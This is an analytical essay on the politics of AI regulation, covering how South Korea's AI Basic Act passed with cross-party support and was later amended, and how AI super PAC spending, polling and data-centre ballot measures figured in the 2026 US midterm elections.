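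In 2024 South Korea's two main parties were the conservative People Power Party, which held the presidency, and the centre-left Democratic Party, which held a majority of seats in the Assembly. In September both had similar AI bills before the new Assembly, but none was advancing, Asia Business Daily reported. By November the parties were working together to pass an AI law that year and repeal an unpopular law on mobile phone subsidies, according to the newspaper's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill*.

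The Assembly's science committee merged 19 bills into one text and approved it unanimously on 26 November, according to Yulchon's *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Both the People Power Party and the opposition could claim the result as their own, since each had contributed bills. People Power Party members had written five, opposition members had written 12, and two were joint efforts, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024).

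A week later President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and on 14 December the Assembly impeached him. The judiciary committee took up the AI bill three days after that. Its members agreed that the law should pass quickly but disagreed about what was in it, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*:

- Kim Yong-min, a Democrat, objected to the exemption for defence and national security. Kim asked whether it could cover the tracking of lawmakers' locations during the martial-law crisis.
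- Park Jun-tae of the People Power Party objected to the science ministry's power to investigate suspected violations, which the committee had added while merging the bills.
- A culture ministry official wanted developers of generative AI to disclose a list of their training data, which would help copyright holders. Kim Hyun, a Democrat, called this "unacceptable".

The science minister, Yoo Sang-im, answered the first objection by promising a separate law on defence if one were needed. On copyright, Yoo said the acting president had ruled against the culture ministry that morning. A Democrat and a minister in a conservative government thus both opposed a duty that developers would have disliked.

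Byoung-il Oh, who leads the digital-rights group Jinbonet, wrote for the international digital-rights network APC that the Act passed "without partisan disagreement" after only two subcommittee meetings. Oh complained that the Act banned no uses of AI and gave no remedies to people harmed by AI systems, and that no lawmakers had fought to protect the public. Kim Yong-min's questions are a partial exception, but the defence exemption stayed in the law.

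The Act provides public support for research, data centres and start-ups, and requires fairly little of companies. They must label AI-generated content and manage the risks of "high-impact" systems in areas such as health care and hiring. Large foreign providers need a representative in South Korea. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), compared with €35 million under the EU's AI Act, according to Lee's 2026 review for the Stimson Center, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. Industry welcomed the bill as an end to uncertainty, according to Asia Business Daily's *Only the National Assembly Plenary Session Remains for the 'AI Basic Act'*.

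Some members also had a local reason to vote yes. Jo In-cheol, a Democrat from Gwangju who had sponsored one of the 19 bills, said the law would help the city as a centre of the AI industry, according to Asia Business Daily's *Jo Incheol*. Local motives like this are behind industrial alignments, but members from places without an AI industry also voted yes, so the roll call can't show how much they mattered.

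Asia Business Daily's *Passage of AI Basic Act and Abolition of Dantong Act* gives the vote totals but doesn't name the four members who did not vote yes or explain their reasons. The committee debate suggests at least two possible objections, that the law gave the security services too much freedom or a ministry too much power, but nothing links either objection to those four votes.

The Act had support from both sides. The People Power Party held 108 of the 300 seats. The other members could have cast at most 192 of the 260 yes votes, so at least 68 People Power Party members must have voted for the Act.

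### When near-unanimity means little

A vote of 260 to 1 is less unusual in South Korea's National Assembly than it would be elsewhere. *Issue-Specific Polarization and Cohesion in a Multi-Party Legislature* (Lee, Kim and Jin, 2026) studied the 17th Assembly, which sat from 2004 to 2008, and found that on average 96.1% of the votes on a bill that reached the floor were yes.

To find out what divided the parties, Lee and colleagues excluded bills without usable roll calls and those with a yes share above 97.5% or below 2.5%. This left 494 of 1,936 bills, about a quarter. The same cutoff would exclude the AI Basic Act, which had a yes share of 98.5%.

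Even on the divided bills, the two main parties seldom opposed each other. Lee and colleagues could sort 471 of the 494 by topic, and majorities of the two parties took opposite sides on 10.3% of those, or about 49 bills. The figure for business bills was only 4.3%. That category's most typical words include "technology", "research" and "invest", so a bill promoting AI would probably have belonged to it. Bills on tax and local government budgets divided the parties much more.

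Most of the bargaining happens in committee, where members amend or withdraw disputed provisions. Bills that don't reach the floor by the end of the term expire. The floor vote therefore mostly shows whether the committee found a text both parties could accept.

The study is a poor guide to how often today's parties clash. The votes it covers are about 20 years old, and both main parties have since changed their names and many of their members. A 2012 law also rewrote the rules on filibusters and on forcing a bill to the floor.

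Lee and colleagues treat absences as missing data, reasoning that they reflect official duties or ineligibility to vote. But 35% of the possible votes in their final sample are missing, and some of those absences were probably boycotts. Korean parties often protest by leaving the chamber, which keeps their "no" votes off the record.

Counting yes votes as a share of all 300 seats makes boycotts easier to spot:

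| Vote | Yes–no–abstain | Yes, share of votes cast | Yes, share of all seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing leases, July 2020 | 185–0–2 | 99% | 62% |
| Special prosecutor for the president's wife, December 2023 | 180–0–0 | 100% | 60% |
| AI Basic Act, December 2024 | 260–1–3 | 98% | 87% |
| National budget, December 2025 | 248–8–6 | 95% | 83% |
| Workplace safety fines, October 2026 | 161–52–6 | 74% | 54% |

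The main opposition party walked out before the housing vote, according to Yoon's *Passage of the Housing Lease Protection Act*. The prosecutor vote looks unanimous, but more than 100 members who voted on an appointment the same day did not take part in it. In total, 284 members voted on the appointment (대한민국국회, 2023). The parties negotiated before the budget vote, according to Asia Business Daily's *Next Year's Budget Bill Passed in Plenary Session*. The AI Basic Act is much more like the budget than like the boycotted bills.

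On 26 December 2024, the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act with cross-party support. The next day, it impeached the acting president, Han Duck-soo, in a party-line vote of 192 to 0. Almost all of the People Power Party's members refused to take part.

### The Act after it passed

On 30 December 2025 the Assembly amended the AI Basic Act, which had not yet taken effect. As before, the science committee combined several bills into one, this time nine, according to MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025). The amendment set up a national AI research institute, encouraged public bodies to use AI and promised help for people with disabilities. MLex's summary gives no vote count. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved*, adds that the amendment included preparations for artificial general intelligence but did not change the disputed rules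 and penalties.

The dispute over penalties was as much about when they should start as how large they should be. In a December 2025 survey of 101 AI start-ups, 98% said they weren't ready to comply, and at least one lawmaker proposed delaying the law until January 2029. Civil society groups thought the rules were already too weak. The science ministry settled the dispute by announcing that it would impose no fines for at least a year after the Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to Lee's Stimson Center review.

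Legislators in Colorado and the EU voted on whether to delay their AI laws, and those votes showed who wanted the rules and who didn't. South Korean members never had to make that choice in public, so the consensus behind the Act has not been tested by the kind of vote that ended the consensus in Colorado.

Companies still complained that they couldn't tell which systems counted as high-impact when the Act had been in force for six months, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026). Members had plenty of changes to suggest. They introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to the journalist Ahn Se-jun (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*. These were some of them:

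| Lead sponsor | Party | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Seong-won | People Power | Let the state designate and manage high-risk models that threaten national security or public safety |
| Kim Hyun | Democratic | Make companies set limits on what AI agents may do |
| Kim Woo-young | Democratic | Drop the labelling duty for simple edits such as colour correction |
| Ahn Cheol-soo | People Power | Divide labelling duties between developers and the services that use their models |
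| Jeon Jong-deok | Progressive | Treat AI that assigns or manages work as high-impact |

A conservative wrote the bill closest to a frontier safety bill, and a Democrat wanted to loosen the labelling rules, so the sponsors' positions don't follow a left-right order. Jeon's bill does fit the usual pattern, since the Progressive Party is a small party to the left of the Democrats. In the 17th Assembly, a small labour party also often voted differently from both main parties on subjects where those two had similar positions. But seven of the nine bills were still pending in the science committee in early August.

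In October, Newspim's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과* (2026) reported that another amendment to the Act had passed. The amendment requires people who build training data with government money to share it through AI Hub, a public site. Like the 2025 amendment, it mainly helps developers.

### False information and online platforms

The science committee also handles the law on information networks, on which the parties have disagreed sharply. The Democrats changed that law in December 2025, six months after their candidate, Lee Jae Myung, won the presidency. According to the Stimson Center review, the change broadened the definition of false information, penalised people who spread it deliberately and pressed large platforms to limit it.

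The conservative People Power Party spoke against the bill for nearly 12 hours and called it a "gag law against the press", according to allkpop's *South Korea's National Assembly passes anti-false information bill led by Democratic Party* (2025). Lee Jung-heon, a Democrat, defended it on the radio and denied that it threatened press freedom. Lee had worked with the conservatives on the AI Basic Act, sponsoring one of the 19 bills that became that law.

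Each party seems to fear state power over speech most when the other party holds it. In this dispute, conservatives appear to be defending free speech against the state, but in 2023, under President Yoon, the Democrats accused a conservative government of using a campaign against "fake news" to silence broadcasters. Texas and California legislators divided in much the same way over what platforms should remove.

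Democratic members proposed competition rules for large online platforms, including bills that would stop dominant platforms from favouring their own products. The bills stalled in 2025 after US officials objected during trade talks that such rules would single out American companies. That November the South Korean government promised the United States that its platform rules would not discriminate against American firms. The Assembly held no floor vote on the bills, so there is no record of how many Democrats would have put the rules ahead of a trade deal.

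### Personal data

On 20 August 2026 the Assembly amended the Personal Information Protection Act, adding an exception that lets AI developers use personal data they collected lawfully when anonymous or pseudonymous data isn't enough for a project, according to Newspim's *AI 개발에 개인정보 활용 길 열렸다* (2026). Japan's Diet had loosened its own data law for the same purpose six weeks earlier, against the votes of several opposition parties.

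The Democrats and their allies had enough seats to pass the amendment by themselves, so its passage doesn't show that South Korea's parties agreed. It does show that the Assembly was willing to weaken a protection for the public when that helped the AI industry. The Assembly had also done this when it left training-data disclosure out of the AI Basic Act.

### Which path would a safety bill take?

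South Korea already has a weak version of a frontier safety law. Article 32 of the AI Basic Act requires safety measures for the largest models, which a draft of the detailed rules defined as those trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Both parties voted for this requirement, but it was part of a law that also gave industry many benefits, and the government then suspended the fines.

Heavier penalties would probably divide the parties. On 1 October 2026 the Assembly voted 161–52 to fine companies up to 5% of their operating profit if workers keep dying in accidents. The People Power Party opposed the bill because of its cost to business and possible effect on hiring, according to Park Yun-ho's *'반복 산재 땐 영업이익 5% 과징금'* (2026). The vote follows the left–right baseline. Under that law, a company with an operating profit of 100 billion won could owe 5 billion won, more than 160 times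 the highest fine in the AI Basic Act.

The subject of a safety bill might soften that opposition. Kim Seong-won's proposal describes powerful models as a threat to national security and infrastructure, and conservatives usually want the state to guard against such threats. A People Power Party member can support it without accepting the Democrats' view of business regulation. But the party may be less enthusiastic about giving such powers to a Democratic president. The proposal's supporters have also yet to defend it against the companies that would have to comply.

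The government's plans favour the committee route. Kim Dong-won's *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선* (2026) reports that on 6 November 2026 the National AI Strategy Committee, a presidential body, decided that ministries should amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before proposing new ones. The government wants to avoid overlapping rules, according to Seoul Shinmun's *AI 입법 중복 막는다* (2026). New duties on frontier developers would then probably go to the science committee, which could merge them with subsidies or looser labelling rules.

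A bill that required safety plans and incident reports, with small fines, would probably pass with votes from both parties. If it tied fines to profits or let officials stop a release, the Democrats might have to pass it alone, and American developers could raise the same trade objections the platforms raised. A bill that controlled what chatbots say about politics would probably restart the fight over the network law. Defence is the exception to the November plan. The government now intends to write a separate law for it, nearly two years after Yoo told Kim Yong-min that one could follow.

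## Voters, campaign money and elections

Most legislators have so far dealt with AI bills through committees and lobbyists, but in 2026 American candidates also had to answer to voters about AI. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in that November's midterm elections, which decided the whole House and about a third of the Senate. AI companies and groups that want stricter rules spent tens of millions of dollars on the elections, and opposition to data centres became a campaign issue in many states.

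### Most voters think AI is moving too fast

In late September, the polling centre AP-NORC asked 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI development in the United States. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% chose "too fast", including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Another 27% chose "about right" and 8% chose "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

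The majority among Republicans is thin. The poll's margin of error was 2.9 points for the whole sample, which implies about 5 points for a party group of 750 people, so the true Republican share could be slightly below half. The 22-point gap between the parties is too large to be due to sampling error.

About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on both. They differed more on what they would trade for safety. Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats cared more about the environment.

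Support for rules was even broader in a Quinnipiac poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), with 91% of Americans saying the country should establish safety guardrails for AI. If Republicans were 30% of the sample, 70% of them would still have agreed even if the other 9% of respondents, who disagreed or had no opinion, were all Republicans. But "guardrails" could mean anything from a warning label to a ban on releasing a model, so the poll doesn't show how many would support a particular bill.

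Public concern also doesn't reliably produce strict laws. Japan's AI Promotion Act has no penalties, although 77% of Japanese respondents had wanted AI regulated. That figure is for the whole public, so it doesn't show whether Japanese voters divide by party as Americans do.

### How party cues could divide them

Many people who tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast have probably never had to choose between two AI bills. Their opinion is broad but weakly held because it isn't tied to a policy or to their other political commitments. When a specific bill appears, voters may save effort by checking which side their party is on. Party leaders also supply new arguments, so a Republican who is worried about AI might still oppose a safety bill after hearing that it would help China.

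Experiments on other subjects show how strong party cues can be. In studies published in 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed liberal and conservative students either a generous welfare programme or a strict one. Without party labels, liberals preferred the generous programme and conservatives the strict one. When Cohen told them which party backed the proposal, they mostly followed their party, however generous the programme was.

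Because Donald Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on many issues, the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope could later tell some survey respondents that he supported the liberal position and others that he supported the conservative one. Republicans became more supportive of whichever position they were told he held.

Opinions on AI could be easier to change, since most people have had less time to form them. But voters have little faith in either party's judgement on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their party would handle AI better.

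Trump has already given Republicans a cue by opposing an AI slowdown, citing China. That may be one reason fewer Republicans than Democrats think AI is moving too fast, but a single poll can't show whether Republican opinion changed after he spoke. The state legislators surveyed in 2021 also shared a general concern about AI but disagreed by party over formal rules.

### Two campaigns with opposite aims

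AI money entered the elections mainly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns but can't give money to candidates or coordinate with them. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

Leading the Future, the larger network, wants light regulation and one national standard that overrides state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. The network supports Democrats through the group Think Big and Republicans through the group American Mission.

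Public First, its rival, wants stronger safeguards and also has an arm for each party. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that none of the money went to elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

Neither network wanted AI policy to belong to one party, but their advertisements often appealed to voters' existing party loyalties. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, and another that called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior". A candidate who wins after advertisements like these has no mandate from voters on AI.

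Groups that favour faster AI development still spent more on Republicans ($18.5 million by late October) than on Democrats ($11 million), according to Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*.

### The Bores primary

The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, the elections in which parties choose their candidates. They spent about two-fifths of it on one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's frontier safety law. He ran in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district.

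Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Total outside spending passed $40 million, making the race the most expensive House primary of the election cycle. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

Voters who chose Lasher over Bores weren't necessarily rejecting frontier safety rules, because Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The result looks like a victory for Leading the Future, but it doesn't show that the attack advertisements worked, since Bores had nearly twice as much AI money behind him as against him.

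The race could still affect how state legislators behave. A sponsor of a frontier safety bill who hopes to run for Congress now knows that opponents may spend millions against them and that a rival network may spend more in support, though such support didn't prevent Bores's loss. Whether this discourages new bills depends on whether legislators find the threat of opposition or the promise of support more believable.

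### Why win rates say little about influence

The networks became more cautious after June. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

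Safe seats can make a political spender look much more successful than it is. Fairshake, a super PAC network funded by the cryptocurrency industry and a model for the AI groups, said it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

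Even the lower figure doesn't measure the money's influence, which depends on how each candidate would have done without it. Groups may back likely winners to gain their goodwill, which raises the win rate, or help allies at risk of losing, which lowers it.

The table shows the main AI spending in eight races, using figures from Sataua, Stan and White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. Some of the money went to primaries earlier in the year.

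| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Lasher |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Graham (R) | – | Andrews (D) |
| Florida 25th | $260,000 for Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Singer (R) | Moskowitz (D) |
| Montana 1st | $590,000 for Flint (R) | – | Forstag (D) |
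| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Buckhout (R) | – | Davis (D) |
| Colorado 8th | – | $600,000 against Evans (R) | Rutinel (D) |
| Alabama 2nd | – | $960,000 for Marques (R) | Figures (D) |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | About $270,000 for Ricketts (R) | Ricketts (R) |

Democrats won all six general-election races against Republicans, whichever network had backed them. Ricketts, the only Republican winner, faced an independent. Party therefore predicts these results much better than AI money does. Several Republicans backed by Public First also lost, though the group called the elections "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

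The Florida race also shows that the networks' choices only loosely matched the usual party positions on regulation. The network that wanted light rules supported the Democrat, and the one that wanted stronger safeguards spent more than three times as much on the Republican.

The industry spent more on the Senate race in South Carolina than on any other competitive general election. Darline Graham had been in the Senate only since July, when she took over the seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and used the industry's support against her. A poll published on 28 October had them tied at 48%, and Andrews won by 51.1% to 46.7%. The money may have cost Graham votes by making the attack believable, or it may have kept the race closer than it would otherwise have been in a bad year for Republicans.

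Campaign spending can also influence politicians it never targets. White argues that much of the crypto network's power in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of it, and that its losses have reduced that fear. The same is probably true of Leading the Future, which lost its most visible November race. The election results can't confirm this, because the effect would appear in how members vote in 2027.

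### Data centres unite voters but divide lawmakers

Opposition to data centres is a good test of the populist alignment because it sets local residents against some of the world's largest companies. In a May Gallup survey, seven in ten Americans opposed having an AI data centre built in their community. In November, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026).

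Ten Ohio cities and villages voted on charter amendments to restrict very large data centres, and all ten approved them. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that measures against data centres won more than 70% of the vote in several Ohio towns. In a town with two competitive parties, a measure can hardly win that much support unless many supporters of both parties vote for it. Conserve Ohio, which campaigned for the charter amendments, is bipartisan.

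Of the five AI subjects on which Newsweek scored lawmakers, data centres divide the parties in Congress most, even though the public seems most united on them. Newsweek scored every member from 1, for a sceptic, to 5, for a "booster", using votes and public statements. In its *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97. The party averages were close on safety, regulation, national security, and jobs and the economy.

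The gap between the party averages counts against the populist explanation. It is 1.67 points on a four-point scale, which means that party matters a lot, although averages can't rule out a few anti-establishment Republicans who side with left-wing Democrats. Every winning candidate whom Ruddock names as a critic of data centres is a Democrat, including the governors-elect of Georgia and Texas.

The ballot measures probably attracted voters from both parties partly because a measure on a zoning rule has no party label and concerns a particular piece of land. When Congress or candidates for governor take up the subject, party leaders, donors and a president who supports rapid construction become involved.

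Republicans were already adjusting before the election. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio had welcomed data centres to the state as lieutenant governor, but in the Senate he sponsored a bill to stop households from paying for the grid upgrades that data centres need. He still lost to Sherrod Brown, after groups critical of AI spent more against Husted than against any other candidate.

Newsweek also found that 13 of 15 defeated House Republicans (87%) had records favouring AI. Republicans in Congress tended to be more favourable on data centres anyway, and the party had a terrible election, so this alone doesn't show that voters punished them for supporting AI. Testing that requires comparing them with the Republicans who kept their seats. If close to 87% of those Republicans also favoured AI, the finding means very little.

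### Does the anger extend to model safety?

Most complaints about data centres have little to do with what AI models can do. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists electricity costs, land use and local control among voters' concerns. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, found anger about utility bills and pollution. In Georgia, where electricity bills had become a campaign issue, Democrats won control of the state's utility commission for the first time since 1996.

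A lawmaker can respond to those complaints without regulating AI models. Ending a tax break, as James Talarico proposed in Texas, makes a data centre more expensive, and a local ban moves it somewhere else, but neither requires developers to test their models or report accidents.

A general pause on building data centres would affect safety more, because developers need them to train and run their largest models. But voters who want a pause to keep their electricity bills down might drop the demand if companies agreed to pay for their own power, and safety groups would then lose them as allies.

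Some politicians do connect the two subjects. Bernie Sanders told CNN that AI had become a major campaign issue across the country. He has called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told Sledge that companies had underestimated public dislike of both the building boom and systems that will "maybe kill us all".

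The AP-NORC poll suggests that safety could have broader support among politicians than data centres do. Supporters of both parties gave similar priority to human control over AI, and Newsweek's scores for lawmakers were close on safety. Those scores deserve caution because Congress has held almost no recorded votes on model safety, so many of them must rest on public statements.

### Democrats take control of Congress

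According to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign. Voters were also angry about the cost of living, corruption and immigration raids, so the result isn't a referendum on AI. It will still change who decides which AI bills Congress considers.

Democrats gained at least seven Senate seats, in North Carolina, South Carolina, Texas, Ohio, Iowa, Kansas and Maine. On the morning after the election, the Senate races in Alaska and Mississippi were still too close to call, and NBC projected that Democrats would hold at least 258 of the 435 House seats, according to *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026).

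The Democratic caucus had 47 senators before the election. Seven gains and no losses would give it 54, which changes the arithmetic for AI bills:

| Senate bill | Votes needed from the other party before the election | Votes needed with 54 Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Backed by every Democrat | 13 Republicans | 6 Republicans |
| Backed by every Republican | 7 Democrats | 14 Democrats |

It therefore becomes much harder to block state AI laws against the wishes of most Democrats. A safety bill becomes easier to pass but still needs some Republican votes, and Susan Collins of Maine, an early Republican opponent of the 2025 moratorium, lost her seat.

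Democrats will chair every committee from January 2027. Ted Cruz will lose the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, and Maria Cantwell, its senior Democrat, is most likely to succeed him. She takes a strict position on testing, so under her the committee would probably start closer to Public First's position than to Leading the Future's. In the House, Speaker Mike Johnson will no longer control the schedule.

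Committee chairs can also investigate companies without passing a law. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, said technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". Hearings could produce documents that strengthen the case for a safety bill. They could also turn AI into a dispute between Democratic chairs and a Republican president, giving voters the party cues they have mostly lacked on AI.

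Trump will still be able to veto any bill. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. With 258 House seats and 54 Senate seats, Democrats would need 32 Republicans in the House and 13 in the Senate to join them.
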